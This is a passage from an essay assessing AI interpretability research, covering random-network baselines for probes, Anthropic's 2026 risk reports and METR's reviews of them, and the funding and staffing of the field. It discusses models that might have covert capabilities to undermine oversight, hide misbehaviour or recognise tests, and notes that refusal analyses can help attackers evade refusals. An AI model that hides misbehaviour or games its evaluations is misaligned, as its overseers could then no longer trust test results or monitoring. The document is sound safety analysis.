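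Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model, after setting all its parameters to random values. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing about films or language. In other studies, saliency maps, SAEs, circuit discovery and methods that match a network to a simpler causal model have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

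A probe can succeed on a random network because the words of the review still affect the activations. Random layers scramble the information about those words without destroying all of it, so the probe can learn to recover what remains. In that case, the probe's success doesn't show that the model learned anything, because the information came from the input.

The remedy Méloux and colleagues propose is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained model, then

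*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely produce such a good result. If 1 of 100 copies matches the trained model, *p* is 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%. Twenty copies are enough to get below the customary 5% threshold, because the smallest possible *p* is then 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%.

They tried this on three tasks, using 100 randomised networks each time:

- **Film reviews.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The later layers showed an upward trend.
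- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks at showing whether a word was a noun, a verb and so on.
- **Geography.** Researchers had reported that language models represent where places are. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the lists of numbers that encode the place names already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, before any layer had processed them. After passing through random layers, they still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than this, so it had learned some geography of its own.

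Probes can still be useful despite these results. A probe that recognises negative reviews does so even if one on a random network would do as well. A developer who uses a probe as a monitor mainly needs to know its error rates on realistic data. The comparison with random networks matters when the safety case includes a claim about the model itself, such as that it has learned to represent honesty.

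### When two explanations fit equally well

A finding can pass the random-network test and still be the wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues think the problem is deeper, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations. Suppose either of two pathways, A or B, is enough on its own to make a model produce a harmful answer. To test a proposed pathway, researchers commonly switch off everything else and check whether the model still produces that answer. Pathway A passes, so a researcher may report it as the mechanism, even though pathway B would also have passed.

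Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the two pathways are equally simple. But if the researcher switches off only A and the behaviour continues, another pathway must be able to produce it. This matters for safety because a developer who found only A might remove it and declare the problem solved. Méloux and colleagues note that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate such pathways.

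They therefore recommend that researchers report every explanation the evidence still allows, along with the uncertainty and the alternatives they have ruled out. Many of these checks take little compute. Some need only a single run of the model, or less, and none of the checks for finished models requires retraining. The recommendation doesn't apply to exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them, but it would apply to a finding that a developer offers as evidence of safety.

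### What role internals play in Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is far more elaborate than the 2025 pilot. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, as they stood in mid-July, and argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight methods. Others are that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about.

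No heading in this part of the report mentions interpretability, activations or probes. Evidence from model internals probably enters through the alignment assessment, the set of tests Anthropic runs before release. That assessment supports one of four sub-claims about unknown misalignment. The other three concern experience with earlier models, attempts to train misaligned models on purpose, and the training process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also used an alignment assessment as one of several claims. Anthropic used steering in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and natural language autoencoders in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Findings from these methods may strengthen one part of the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on understanding how the models work.

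Internals could have their greatest value in testing the claim about covert capabilities, because much of the rest relies on it. If a model can't hide misbehaviour, the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence. If it can, the same fact means much less. A made-up example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail, each with a 5% chance:

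0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

Now suppose all three estimates assume that the model can't hide what it is doing. If there is a 2% chance that this is wrong, and each safeguard would then fail half the time, the added risk is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%

or 20 times as much. Evidence that lowered the 2% to 1% would nearly halve the total risk. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often. White-box tools could help to investigate both possibilities, though a clean result would again depend on an unknown catch rate.

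Some failures of a safety case have nothing to do with the model's internals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Even a complete explanation of how Claude works would not have revealed that the filters were off. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but it changed its February risk rating from very low to low and said there was an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us".

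### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic has raised its risk ratings as its models have improved. It judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would need to speed up its work on reducing risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings then rose from "very low" to "low".

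METR's reviews have sometimes judged an argument separately from its conclusion. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low.

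Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then assessed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

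So the reviewers accepted that the models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but not that Anthropic had shown the models wouldn't try. Reassurance based on inability won't last as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automated research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of research ability have also saturated, so they can no longer show how far a model's abilities extend. A developer in that position needs better evidence about safeguards or motives, and interpretability might supply some of it.

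Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can't run the analysis on a randomised network or look for a second pathway, so they have to trust the developer's account of any experiment on a model's internals. METR received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data for its November review, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. This access makes a safety case easier to check, but reviewers would also need activations or the model itself to check claims about internals.

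### What official rules ask for

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, asks for something close to a safety case. Developers who sign it agree to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The evaluation methods it suggests are mostly behavioural, and include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and experiments on models with planted flaws. Developers could add evidence from a model's internals, but the code does not require them to explain the model's mechanisms before releasing it.

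Some laws require explanations for a different reason. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where he considers the opacity of AI models a legal barrier to using them. A lender may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Correctly explaining one decision is a much smaller task than showing that a model will never behave dangerously. But the problem Méloux and colleagues describe remains, because an applicant cannot tell a true explanation from a merely plausible one.

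## Is too much research effort going into interpretability?

Interpretability can be worth funding and still get too much money. Critics who call it a distraction are making a claim about the next researcher or dollar, so its successes and failures so far can't show whether they are right. They are right only if that person or money would reduce risk more in testing, training or monitoring, and would go there if it didn't go to interpretability.

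### What one more researcher adds

Let *i* be the reduction in risk from one more person in interpretability and *d* the reduction from one more person in direct methods. Let *t* be the chance that someone who leaves interpretability moves to direct methods instead of leaving safety work. Moving people out helps only if

*t* × *d* > *i*

Suppose direct work is one and a half times as useful as interpretability, with *d* = 3 and *i* = 2. If 80% of the researchers who leave interpretability move to direct methods, the average gain is 2.4 per researcher, which is more than the 2 lost. If only half do, the average gain is 1.5, and the shift makes people less safe even though direct work is more useful per researcher.

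Critics also tend to compare what whole fields have achieved, which can mislead because early researchers usually take the easiest problems. Imagine that a field's total benefit grows with the square root of its size, and that direct work is twice as productive at any given size. With 100 people in interpretability and 500 in direct work, the totals are

interpretability: √100 = 10

direct work: 2 × √500 ≈ 44.7

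Direct work has achieved more than four times as much. But the next person adds

interpretability: √101 − √100 ≈ 0.050

direct work: 2 × (√501 − √500) ≈ 0.045

and so is slightly more useful in interpretability. A third field with only 25 people, no more productive than interpretability, would gain about 0.099 from one more, twice as much as either. The real curves are unknown, and interpretability's could even bend the other way, if a partial explanation of a model is worth little until it is nearly complete.

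Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the money. They warn that heavy spending on it could delay behavioural safeguards. Computing power is the easiest resource to redirect. Training one of the tools used for circuit tracing on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the same chips could run behavioural tests instead.

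### Counting people and papers

The most detailed count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which estimates the number of full-time staff in many areas and lists the year's papers and posts. Some of its figures are:

| Area | Full-time staff | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
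| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering, including steering | 20–100 | 15 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Safety training | Over 500 | 18 |
| Filters and other safeguards on models in use | 100+ | 6 |
| Reading written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Containing models that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 | 22 |

Whether interpretability looks overstaffed depends on which area it is compared with. Safety training has far more people than any area of interpretability. But reverse engineering probably has more people than work on reading models' written reasoning, and at least twice as many as containment. If returns diminish as in the example above, critics have a better case for moving people into those two small areas than into safety training.

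Adding up the staff estimates for all 14 of the review's white-box areas gives a range of about 380 to 930 people. This is probably too high, because the areas overlap. For example, the entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability list the same ten people and give the same staff estimate. The review's list of works has 202 entries for white-box research and 183 for tests and red-teaming, but it also includes some works more than once.

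Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. It also used only public information, so the count misses work that companies keep private. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reported that a language model seemed to have invented three titles in a section on a different subject, although their links were correct.

Another count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff, fewer than the first count's upper estimate for white-box work alone. Interpretability is among its three largest categories. The author guessed each organisation's headcount after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising the figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher. The two counts differ too much to say with much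 confidence what share of safety researchers work on interpretability.

Both counts are small compared with the effort to make AI more capable. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five leading AI companies. Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A company that wants more people in testing could therefore move them from its product teams rather than its interpretability team.

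### Where the money comes from

The largest published sums are private investments in Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Interpretability news and trends* (2026). Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts its valuation at $1.25 billion and its total funding at $209 million.

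By November, the possible price had risen at least fourfold. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

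These figures show strong commercial demand, but they don't measure how much money interpretability takes from other safety work. When one company buys another, the purchase price goes to shareholders, and only the buyer's later spending funds research. Goodfire's investors expect a return, so without Goodfire most would probably have backed another start-up, perhaps one that makes AI more capable, rather than a charity that tests models. Investment like this could still hurt direct work by raising salaries and drawing researchers away.

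Interpretability competes more directly with testing for grants, because a foundation or government agency may choose between them within one safety budget. Arb Research describes the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly" and elsewhere lists the US National Science Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute as funders. But its entries on interpretability give no amounts, so they don't show what share of grant money the field receives.

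The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to advance interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. The plan set no budget for the programme and did not rank the three areas. It therefore shows official interest in interpretability, but not a decision to favour it over direct methods.

### Who would move, and where to

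Some interpretability researchers have already done more direct safety work. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team helped build the probes that now monitor Gemini for misuse. They had useful skills and could make the move without changing employer, because they already worked for the company that owned the model.

University researchers can't do much of the direct work that matters most, such as testing a filter on real conversations or changing how a company trains its models, unless the company gives them access. Arb Research names academic groups among the funders of several kinds of white-box research, while the big companies pay for most safeguards. An academic who studies the neurons of an open model gives up a chance to improve Claude's filters only if Anthropic offers one. But the same academic could red-team public chatbots or build benchmarks instead, so interpretability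 does compete with some kinds of direct work.

Companies can give outside researchers more choice over what to study by granting them access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. These four groups can employ only a small fraction of the researchers who might want such access.

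Newcomers may also struggle to move from interpretability to testing, because many safety organisations have money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise juniors. One experienced researcher who moved could open places for several juniors, so critics who want a quick shift should concentrate on persuading senior people.

Others would leave safety research altogether, because their interest is in how networks work. A low *t* in the formula above already reflects the loss from their departure, but the loss could be greater if they joined a team that makes models more capable.

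### How much research should stay exploratory

The DeepMind team complains that curiosity-driven work attracts too many people, which is a narrower complaint than the critics'. Acting on it avoids most of the difficulties of moving researchers to other work, because a researcher who turns to practical problems can keep the same skills, tools and often the same job.

Arb Research's estimates give this view some support, with 150 to 300 people working on reverse engineering and sparse coding, compared with 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. But monitoring concepts and activation engineering are practical too, and including them raises the second range to between 100 and 260, which nearly closes the gap. People working in the same area can also have different aims. For example, one researcher may train an SAE to audit a model, while another trains one to learn how models represent grammar.

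The estimates also date from around the time the DeepMind team announced its change of strategy. Anthropic's team has since turned towards practical work as well, so the most ambitious research probably gets a smaller share of the effort now. If every team follows the same advice, the field could end up doing too little exploration, even if the advice was right for the first team.

Some exploratory work should continue, since work such as the 2021 study of memory in transformers proved useful only later. But we can't infer from such examples whether its share should be a tenth or a half. A funder could learn more by following a sample of exploratory projects for several years and counting how many led someone outside interpretability to do something differently.

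### Whether insights speed up AI

If interpretability did harm as well as good, *i* would be smaller than it looks and could be negative. A better understanding of networks might help companies build more capable ones. Companies have strong commercial reasons to use such gains and weaker ones to accept new restrictions, and any developer can use a published finding.

Interpretability research has advanced AI capabilities at least on a modest scale, since most of the improvements that Potts credits to it made models more capable. These improvements don't show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result, because companies try many changes to their models and someone might have found the same improvements by trial and error. Even Segerie has largely stopped worrying that interpretability research will speed up the arrival of powerful AI.

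Moving interpretability researchers to direct methods wouldn't necessarily reduce how much they speed up AI. Arb Research attributes most safety training to the teams that refine models after their initial training, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is also a better product. A researcher who joined such a team might therefore speed up AI more than they did through interpretability.

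Defenders reply that the same understanding also improves safety work. This is true of steering and probes, but a finding that brings a dangerous model forward by a year and its safeguards forward by only six months still leaves people with less time to prepare. The balance depends on the finding, so researchers could reasonably publish a method for detecting sabotage while holding back one for training models more cheaply.

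Attackers can use some findings too. Barez and colleagues give the example that a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests might help someone write requests that don't trigger the refusal. Methods for correcting a false belief in a model can also insert one. Barez and colleagues don't think this justifies secrecy in general, because open research also lets outsiders find and report faults. Red-teaming has the same drawback, since a list of successful attacks is useful to attackers until developers fix the weaknesses.

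### Whether the research reassures people too much

Impressive research can also make the public or politicians think that companies understand their models better than they do. Some critics think this has been interpretability's main effect so far, and accuse companies of using the research to look responsible while they build more powerful systems.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz clearly overstated the science in 2023, when it told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI models being black boxes. The firm invests in AI companies and stood to gain if legislators believed the claim. Two years later, Amodei, whose company has one of the largest interpretability teams, still described the lack of understanding of these models as unprecedented.

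The accusation against the companies themselves is harder to support. Anthropic's August 2026 case that its models pose a low risk does not depend on understanding how the models work. White-box tools have also countered unwarranted reassurance. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 cast doubt on its perfect score in alignment tests. Behavioural tests can mislead the public too, when models recognise that they are being tested.

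Commercial ties are a more specific reason for concern. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in the same year it chose Goodfire as an independent assessor. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but a company that hopes to be bought has a reason to avoid embarrassing the buyer. A testing company in the same position would have the same conflict.

Researchers can make their findings harder to overstate by reporting how much of a model they examined. For example, Barez and colleagues recommend that a team that searched only the most influential 10% of a model's components and connections report that it found no mechanism for deception there, rather than claim that none exists.
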